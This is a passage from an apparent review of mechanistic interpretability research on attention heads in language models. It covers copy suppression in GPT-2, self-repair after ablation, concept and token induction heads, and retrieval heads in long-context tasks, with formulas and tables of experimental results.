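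*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the circuit does better than the full model on sentences that repeat both names. The circuit keeps only the paths that lead from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, so the second "Mary" can't interfere. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the full model, with a normalized faithfulness of 0.77 (1 is ideal). The full model reuses all the circuit's components on these sentences but with more inputs, so the circuit's list of heads generalizes to them better than its list of connections between heads.

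### Suppressing "love" after "All's fair in love and"

The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found that, more generally, the head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict if that token already appears in the text.

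Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. At "and", the layers before L10H7 already favor "love", the word just before it. Researchers can see this by multiplying the unfinished residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens.
2. L10H7 forms its query from this vector. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
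3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love". The softmax then shifts probability to the other candidates, including "war".

Suppose the model would otherwise give "love" a probability of 0.4 and "war" 0.2. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability of "love" falls to about 0.20 and that of "war" rises to about 0.27, even though the head doesn't change the logit of "war".

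An induction head matches earlier text against the current token, while L10H7 matches it against the token that the model is about to predict. On the name task, that token is "Mary", so the rule that helps with "love" suppresses the right answer. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

### The evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues checked the third step by calculating what the head would write if it attended to one token at a time. In this calculation, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head lowered most when attending to them, and 98.86% were within the lowest 5% of the vocabulary. The result largely held on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten the head lowered most in 78.24% of cases. The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words, such as "of" and "the".

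The head often suppresses a closely related token even more than the token it attends to. For example, when it attends to "prisons", it can suppress "prison" most. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

For the second step, they built a QK table in which each row is a predicted token and each column is a token in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. For example, a prediction of "love" draws more attention to "love" than to any other token in the vocabulary.

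GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so a head that simply matched identical tokens might look in that test as if it matched predictions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with queries based on the current token instead of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

They also wanted to know how much of the head's activity this mechanism covers, so they designed an ablation that removes everything else. On the OV side, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the attended token. On the QK side, they kept the output from the 5% of source tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence $D$, and compared this with averaging out the head's direct effect entirely:

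$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole direct effect removed}}}$$

The ablation preserved 76.9% of the effect. The OV restriction alone preserved 81.1%, and the QK restriction alone preserved 95.2%.

The 95.2% shows that the head acts mainly through tokens the model is predicting. The ablation keeps the head's own attention weights, however, so the result doesn't explain how the head finds those tokens. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the predicted token's direction alone, they preserved only 25%. Allowing for related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61%, still well below 95.2%.

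The 76.9% should also be compared with other heads' scores. L10H7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but some of the restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect for many of those heads. The share explained by copy suppression also depends on the measure. It is 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss. L10H7 worsens predictions on almost as many tokens as it improves them, though it helps on average.

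The reason such heads form is unknown. L10H7 makes the model less overconfident, while most heads make it more overconfident, but this could be a side effect. L10H7 also had the strongest negative score of any head in GPT-2 Small on repeated random tokens, where it suppresses the token that an induction head would promote. Olsson and colleagues found heads in large models with good prefix matching but negative copying scores, and these may therefore be doing the same thing.

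There is some evidence of copy suppression in other models. The QK test picked out two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a head in Google's Gemma 3 12B that suppresses the original answer when the prompt negates it. Undoing the part of the head's output that came from the answer tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable. This head also suppresses through attention, in a much larger model, but it responds to negation, so the mechanism may be different.

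### When removing the copying heads changes little

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. This was an early example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for ablated ones.

Copy suppression explains part of it. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have much less to suppress. Without this input, the negative heads attended about equally to "Mary" and to the first "John". The backup heads changed in the opposite way. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are gone, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

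Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Removing the name mover also ends the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. If a backup head then adds 1, the total falls by only 1. An experimenter who measured only this net change would estimate the name mover's effect at a third of its direct effect.

To divide the real repair among heads, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. The share of head $c$ is

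$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where $x$ is a head's contribution before and $y$ its contribution after. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. They behave like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe, whose opposition shrinks along with the signal. But the backup heads do start to copy, so on this task weaker opposition is only part of the explanation.

*The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a model. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues guessed was the cause of self-repair, can't be the whole cause.

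Some self-repair doesn't require any later head to change its output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda attribute it to the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. On average, this offset around 30% of the removed head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as a rough indication. They also saw the backup heads moving names in ordinary text when no head was ablated, so "backup" describes only their role on this task.

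Self-repair makes removing one head at a time a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one, and checked whether the eight backup heads ranked above the others. This ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also ranked the heads by how much each one's importance grew after the name movers were removed, and that ranking scored 0.94.

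Negative heads cause a different error. Removing one improves performance on the name task, so a search for components that help would leave them out, even though they are part of what the model does.

Ablation can still help find circuits. Rushing and Nanda note that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones tend to stand out even so. They also remark, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that is right, removing a single induction head has a small effect more because other heads already do the same work than because other heads take over afterwards.

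### Copying the wrong name early in training

In a fully trained model, copying and the mechanisms that suppress it are already in balance. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how that balance develops in three Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training. They counted how often each model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one. Accuracy began near 50%, fell to about a third within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and later rose to nearly 100%.

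The models were not getting worse in general. The smallest one's loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.68 nats between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a period that includes the low point. Nine other training runs of that model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below chance. But the failure is in how the models ranked the two names relative to each other. At the low point, the smallest model's top prediction was neither name in 98.67% of the prompts.

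| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Logit difference at that point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Gain from neutralizing the copying heads | 0.804 | 0.285 | 0.381 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second "John", at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same, at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Share of the later improvement gained by transplanting this head | 35% | 68% | 41% |

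To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to promote the repeated name. They replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. On new names and templates, this improved the logit difference in all three models. On a stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain relative to an unrelated third name, the improvement was clear only in the two smaller models.

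A second experiment tested whether the heads copy. The researchers replaced only the information that the heads read at the first "John" with information from another name. In the smallest model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit of the other name rose by 2.26, so the heads' output changes with the name they read.

Suppression develops later in training. In each trained model, Dahiya and Blondin identified the head whose removal most reduced performance on this task. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. When accuracy is at its lowest, the same head hardly attends to the name. In the smallest model, its attention to the name rose from 0.009 to 0.849 over the next 1,000 steps, as accuracy recovered.

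They then copied the head's final weights into the early snapshot and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81% in the three models. Transplanting eight random heads closed at most 11% of the gap between the early and final logit differences. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the two smaller models below chance, so the head had not yet learned even a weak form of the operation.

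On this task, the Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers the logit of the right one. A prediction triggers L10H7. The evidence on the Pythia head shows where it attends and what it writes, but not whether a prediction triggers it too.

Dahiya and Blondin saw the same order in two separately trained GPT-2 models, where early processing of the repeated name was harmful before the later suppressing head had any effect. They found no such reversal in a test of subject-verb agreement.

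We don't know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or copying may be right far more often than it is wrong in the training data. Dahiya and Blondin tested a toy version of the second idea by training small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In at least 90% of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the answer was the middle one. In all ten training runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance. A common copying rule with rare exceptions can therefore produce the dip, though this doesn't establish that it did so in Pythia.

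## Copying whole words and their meanings

The names in the GPT-2 task are all single tokens, so copying the token is the same as copying the name. In most text, a word can take several tokens, and its translation may take a different number. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two, "pot" and "atoes". No French token corresponds to "atoes", so a head that copies one token at a time has nothing to attend to when "atoes" should come next.

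Feucht and colleagues argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name as one unit. These work in parallel with the induction heads described so far, which they call token induction heads.

The idea comes from the dual-route model in the psychology of reading, which holds that people read familiar words as wholes and sound out unfamiliar ones. A brain injury can damage the ability to sound out words but spare the ability to read them whole. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", so he evidently still had access to the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads whose removal has a similar effect on a language model. They used four open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

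### Finding heads that carry "waxwing"

In their main example, "waxwing", the name of a bird, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". To find heads that copy the whole word, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Write a prompt of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". Suppose the last random token is "bar".
2. Write a second prompt that ends the same way but has different random tokens before the line break, so "waxwing" no longer appears there.
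3. Run the first prompt and save one head's output at the second "bar".
4. Run the second prompt, replace the head's output at "bar" with the saved one, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

At the second "bar", a token induction head attends to the first "w". The vector at that "w" contains no information about "ax", because no position has access to later tokens, so the head helps to predict "w" but not "ax". If a head's output at "bar" makes "ax" more likely one position later, the head is probably carrying the whole word. The patch changes only the vector at "bar", so later heads must still move the information from there to "w".

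The concept copying score of a head $h$ is the average increase over a set $C$ of names and phrases with several tokens:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(c_2)\right]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the name, such as "ax". Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names from a dataset of facts, including that of the bassist Paul Chambers. For the token copying score, they replaced each name with random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and measured the first of them:

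$$\text{TokenCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{unpatched}}(r_1)\right]$$

They didn't use the first token of a name in either score, because both kinds of head could raise its probability.

A head might also raise the probability of "ax" because it copies any list of tokens, whether or not they form a word. As a control, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on the second random token, $r_2$. Some heads raised its probability, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name.

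The scores are very small. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next highest is about ten times smaller. A single head has little influence when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without the word. The scores are therefore useful for ranking heads, but they don't show how much the model depends on each one.

### Attention to the end of a word

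A head that copies a whole word should attend to the word's last token, because that is the only position in the word with access to all of its tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the top token heads attend to "window" and the top concept heads attend to "ane".

To test this more widely, Feucht and colleagues measured two kinds of attention from the last random token. The next-token matching score is a head's average attention to the first token of a random continuation, much like the prefix-matching score. The last-token matching score is its average attention to the last token of a name. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector, so that attention to a default position with a small value vector counts for little, and then rescaled the results to sum to 1.

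In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. Both correlations were significant in all four models. The second is modest, because last-token matching accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in concept copying scores. A concept head may spread its attention over the whole word, because a model can predict "windowpane" from "window" and "p".

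Few heads rank near the top on both copying scores. Across all heads, the two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. The separation between the two kinds of heads has exceptions, such as the head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b, which also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word.

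### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads are for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists. A prompt might contain ten French words followed by their English translations, and stop just before the tenth translation. They counted how often a model predicted the first token of the right answer, leaving out pairs of words that begin with the same token. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of one kind with their averages over ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the two kinds of ablation had nearly opposite effects:

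| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | "exSh" → "exSh" | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | "hospital" → "hospital" | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalize | "hospital" → "HOSPITAL" | Little change | Little change |
| Translate | "neige" → "snow" | Little change | Accuracy drops |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | "messy" → "neat" | Little change | Accuracy drops |

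The two ablations together are better evidence than one alone, because if removing heads simply disrupted the model, the same tasks should suffer whichever heads were missing. English copying still works after each ablation, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

The other models fit the pattern less neatly. In Llama-3-8b, capitalization seems to use both kinds of head, and in OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. In all four models, though, removing concept heads hurt the tasks that depend on meaning much more than it hurt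 the other tasks.

The results might also reflect word length, since a word with several tokens could need different heads from a word with one. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated some of the tests in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed length. The separation was clearer for words of two or three tokens, but it was still there for single-token words, so length can't be the whole explanation. Removing concept heads did less damage to translation from French when the words were single tokens, so token heads may be able to help with these words.

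*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) looks for a similar division in a different task. Its prompts introduce a technician as "he" and a customer as "she", then return to the technician. The paper treats retrieving "he" together with "technician" as concept copying, and repeating "she" because it was the most recent pronoun as token copying. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 concept-copying heads reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 percentage points. Most of the other models also had a small group of important concept-copying heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B, removing such heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

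Token copying was usually spread over many heads, but in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of copying compete. This is better evidence for the general distinction between them than for the specific heads that Feucht and colleagues found, because the "concept" here is a link between a job and a pronoun, and the copied word is only one token long.

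### Paraphrasing instead of copying

If token heads handle exact wording, a model without them should make mistakes like that of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht and colleagues tested this by giving the models the same sentence twice and having them start it a third time. In the sentence, from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, a commentator finds that he has borrowed "a kind of opalescent light" from a poet.

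The intact Llama-2-7b copied the sentence exactly. With its top 32 token heads removed, it wrote a paraphrase. It changed "In many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Similarly, when given a short piece of Python code that used a loop to collect every second item in a list, Llama-3-8b replaced the loop with a single line that does the same thing.

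These are individual examples, and the results depend on the number of heads. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the models from copying altogether. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b wrote equivalent code. Pythia-6.9b's version of the Nabokov sentence added a claim that the comments were "in general, true". Given a numbered vocabulary list, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words.

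The paraphrases show that a model can lose exact wording while keeping much of the content, but concept heads may not have supplied all of it. Llama-2-7b still reproduced "a kind of opalescent light" word for word, and some of the remaining token heads may have helped.

### The same word in another language

A head that copies meaning should give a similar output for "child" and the Spanish "niño". The test for this adapts an experiment by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They took Llama-2-7b's residual stream vector at the end of a prompt that translated a word such as "book" from German to Italian. They put it into a prompt that translated another word, such as "lemon", from French to Chinese. The result depended on the layer:

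- In layers 0 to 11, the patch changed nothing, and the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese.
- In layers 12 to 16, the model wrote "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it wrote "book" in Italian.

At the final position, then, the model determines the output language before it determines the word. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues averaged a word's vectors over several languages and used the average in place of the original. Translation improved, which would be surprising if each language had its own representation of the word.

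Feucht and colleagues patched only the outputs of concept heads. They took these from a prompt that translated "niño" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The meaning changed, but the output language did not. (Patching function vector heads can do the reverse and change the language while keeping the meaning.)

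The effect was strongest with the top 80 concept heads, about 8% of the model's heads. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) reports that with these heads, the model wrote the substituted word in Chinese almost 40% of the time. That is close to its normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese, so there was little room for a larger effect.

The experiment shows that later layers can express the heads' output in a language that the original prompt didn't contain, but the representation may still be closer to some languages than to others. Feucht and colleagues studied models trained mainly on English and expect the representations to be biased towards it.

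A follow-up looked at what the heads extract from a word's vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added together the OV circuits of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

$$L = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 80} W_O^h W_V^h$$

Multiplying a word's vector by $L$ gives roughly what these heads would write if they all attended to that word. The researchers tested analogies by adding and subtracting the resulting vectors. For example, Athens − Greece + China should be closer to Beijing than to any other word in the test. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time with these vectors, compared with 47% with the original vectors.

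The same calculation with token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The OV circuits of both kinds of head therefore select part of the information at a position, with concept heads extracting more of the meaning and token heads more of the written form.

### Whether copying a meaning is still copying

A copying head, by definition, raises the logit of the token it attends to, but a concept head may not. For example, it attends to "wing" when the next token should be "w", so raising the logit of "wing" would be a mistake. Counting copying heads from token tables could therefore miss concept heads. Testing on random tokens could also miss them, because a random sequence contains no words to copy.

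A broader definition would count a head as copying if it moves information without changing it much. Concept heads fit this definition better, though they move only part of the information, and much of the processing happens before and after they act. Earlier layers must combine a word's tokens. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". When they multiplied the vector at "inals" by the concept heads' combined OV circuits and the unembedding matrix, the top tokens related to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The model had already combined the two tokens and used the context to choose a meaning.

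Later layers then have to convert the meaning back into tokens, starting with "card". For a translation, they must produce the word with that meaning in the right language. Concept heads are also important for antonyms, but copying the meaning of "messy" is not enough to produce "neat", so something must replace that meaning with its opposite. This supports claim (c), that attention chiefly moves information, more than it supports a literal reading of claim (a), that many heads copy what they attend to. But the ablations don't show which components do the conversion, so other attention heads could be involved as well as MLP layers.

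Olsson and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022, when they proposed "fuzzy" matching of similar tokens and guessed that later layers complete the translation begun by the head they described. But fuzzy matching alone doesn't explain how a four-token phrase becomes a two-token word, which also requires the head to treat the whole phrase as a unit.

The 2022 translation head matched exact repeats as well as translations, whereas Feucht and colleagues found mostly separate heads for copying tokens and copying concepts. The separation may develop gradually, since some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training.

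The 2025 experiments are stronger evidence for flexible output than for flexible matching. In the "waxwing" test, the same token, "bar", comes before the word both times. The vocabulary lists have numbered items, so a head could find the tenth French word by matching the number 10, without comparing meanings. Matching by meaning may be more limited. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that a question about "the pet" does not reach a distant passage about "the cat", while a question that repeats the word "cat" does.

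## Retrieving facts from long documents

To answer a question about a long report, a model may have to find one sentence among tens of thousands of tokens and repeat part of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a small share of attention heads do most of this retrieval, and called them retrieval heads (*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 2024).

### A sentence hidden in a long text

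In the "needle in a haystack" test, the experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One of Wu and colleagues' needles is a tip to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park when visiting San Francisco. The researchers checked that the model couldn't answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

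While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for copying a token if its highest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head attends most to the matching token as the model writes 9 of them, the head scores 0.9. Attending to "Park" while the model writes "sandwich" doesn't raise the score.

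Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Models adapted from the same base model, for chat or for longer texts, had largely the same retrieval heads. Head scores correlated at more than 0.8 between these models, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

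The share is small partly because of the averaging. In one version of Llama 2, 12 heads were active in every context, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored heads separately for each token the model wrote, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the model's 1,024 heads met the copying criterion at each step, but 238, nearly a quarter, met it at least once.

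### What masking the heads does

Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model that Wu and colleagues tested below 50% on new needle tests. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more masked, it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, as heads commonly do when they find no match.

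The effect on other tasks depended on how much the model had to look up. Wu and colleagues tested three cases in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2:

- **Questions about recent news articles.** Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%.
- **Reasoning written out in steps.** Performance fell clearly on exam questions, maths problems and questions that combine several facts. The model often missed important details in the question.
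- **The same problems with only a final answer.** Masking made little difference.

Wu and colleagues suggest that in the last case the model relies on knowledge in its MLP layers. That is plausible for exam questions, but to solve a maths problem the model needs the numbers in the question whether or not it writes out its steps. The model may also solve so few maths problems without written steps that masking makes little difference.

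At each step, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to identify the heads that were retrieving, then ran the step again with only those heads masked. This did more damage than masking the same number of heads, on average, chosen for having the highest overall scores, so overall scores miss heads that matter briefly. But the comparison favors the heads chosen at each step, because the first run had already shown them attending to the right token. The scoring also treats a single error in the random string as a complete failure.

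### How retrieval differs from induction

An induction head attends to a token because the token before it matches the current one, but a retrieval head doesn't need such a match. Suppose a text contains "The office key is with Moreau", and the prompt ends with "Who has the key? Answer:". The token before "Moreau" is "with" and the current token is the colon, so the two don't match. A head that attends to "Moreau" must be using information from the question.

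Retrieval heads and induction heads are harder to tell apart after the first few words of an answer. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head will attend to "sandwich", because "sandwich" followed "eat a" in the needle. This counts fully toward the head's retrieval score, so some heads with high scores may be ordinary induction heads.

In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a strong connection between retrieval heads and induction heads in some models. They selected the 16 heads in each model that paid the most attention from the question to the answer in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, these heads averaged 0.195 on an induction test with repeated random tokens, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. The selected heads tended to attend to the token after a word in the text that matched one in the question, as induction heads do. Those in Mistral did the same, but those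 in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching word itself. Masking the 16 heads in Llama reduced its score on questions about 32,000-token texts from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking random sets of heads from the same layers left a median score of 79.3.

Word matching fails when the evidence is spread over several statements. In one task, the question gives a value, and the model must follow it through a chain of five statements about variables, only the first of which contains the value. Ma and colleagues had Llama re-read only the 2,048 tokens that the heads selected from a 128,000-token text, and it scored 35.8. When they made sure that all five statements were among those tokens, it scored 98.8, so the low score was mainly due to statements the heads had missed.

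The heads can also match a question to a needle that shares no words with it. On 8,000-token texts of this kind, Llama scored 34.8 with the tokens its heads selected and 9.0 with those from a standard keyword search.

### Starting from the question

Wu and colleagues' score can miss heads that find a passage for the model to paraphrase or reason about. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question to the relevant passages, whatever the model went on to write:

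$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{d \in D^*} A_h^{t \to d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ contains the tokens of the relevant passages, and $A_h^{t \to d}$ is the attention of head $h$ from token $t$ to token $d$. If a question has four tokens that place 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 of their attention on the relevant passages, the head scores 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to find query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 original retrieval heads. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads almost eliminated needle retrieval. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores reduced it much less, even though the researchers had chosen those heads with a needle test. The copying score, which measures whether a head attends to the right token as the model writes it, is therefore an incomplete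 guide to which heads the model needs for retrieval.

*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used query-focused heads to improve a model without retraining it. Its diagnostic task was to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still usually ranked the right link in the top 5%, but they gave it much less attention than in a short list.

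The method, DySCO, strengthens that signal before the model writes each token:

1. Run the model partway and average the query-focused heads' attention to each earlier token, mixing in the averages from previous steps.
2. Select the tokens with the highest averages until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. Add $\log \beta$ to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, then run the whole model and choose the next token.

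Adding $\log \beta$ multiplies a token's weight by $\beta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a head gives the selected tokens 10% of its attention in total and $\beta$ is 2, their share rises to $0.2/(0.2+0.9)$, or about 18%.

With 128,000-token prompts, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points (a relative gain of 22%) on MRCR, which involves finding one conversation among many similar ones, and by 6.7 points (18%) on LongBench v2, which requires reasoning over long documents. The model's score also rose by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, which tests whether a model can check claims about whole books. On the path task, accuracy rose from 19% to 33% with 16,000 tokens, but only from 1% to 2% with 32,000.

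The choice of heads mattered most on the path task, where random heads raised accuracy to only 20%. On LongBench v2 with 64,000 tokens, query-focused heads raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, and random heads raised it to 47.0, nearly half that gain. Some of the benefit there may come from concentrating attention in general. DySCO adds only about 4% to 6% to the total computation for a long prompt and an 8,000-token answer, because reading the prompt takes most of the computation. But it makes writing the answer about 1.7 times slower.

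### Evidence in one language, answer in another

A model that reads an English document and answers in German can't copy the English tokens. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, adapted the needle test to this case. A head gets credit if it attends most to the English token that corresponds to the German token the model is writing. They used another language model to match the English and German tokens. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

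In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads for German were also among the top 15 retrieval heads. The strongest transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few. Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind on four benchmarks, with the text and the answer in the same language. The table shows average scores across languages.

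| Benchmark | Model | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| MLQA (answers in the text) | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
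| | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| XQuAD (answers in the text) | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

Masking transition heads did more damage on average in every row, although none of these tasks required translation. Llama's score on English maths problems fell from 73.2 to 3.6. Patel and colleagues think that models reason in a space largely independent of the output language, and that transition heads help turn the result into words. Their role would then be similar to that of concept heads, which copy a word's meaning.

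But masking these heads also damaged Qwen's writing more generally, which accounts for part of the fall in scores. Patel and colleagues examined German exam questions that Qwen got wrong with either transition heads or retrieval heads masked. A language model acting as judge classified 64% of the failures with transition heads masked as incoherent text, such as repetition or nonsense, compared with 13% with retrieval heads masked.

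### Selecting a source and transferring its content

Attention-based retrieval scores measure where a head reads, but not what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". One has a high attention weight of 0.30, but its output hardly affects the logit of "Yuki". A useful head needs both a QK circuit that selects the right source and an OV circuit that writes something relevant to the answer.

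He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied these steps in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They put 100 names into five short prompts, such as one that introduces Einstein as a friend and then asks for the friend's name. To find out which layers can copy a name, they allowed the final position to read it only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 layers:

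1. Run the prompt up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name.
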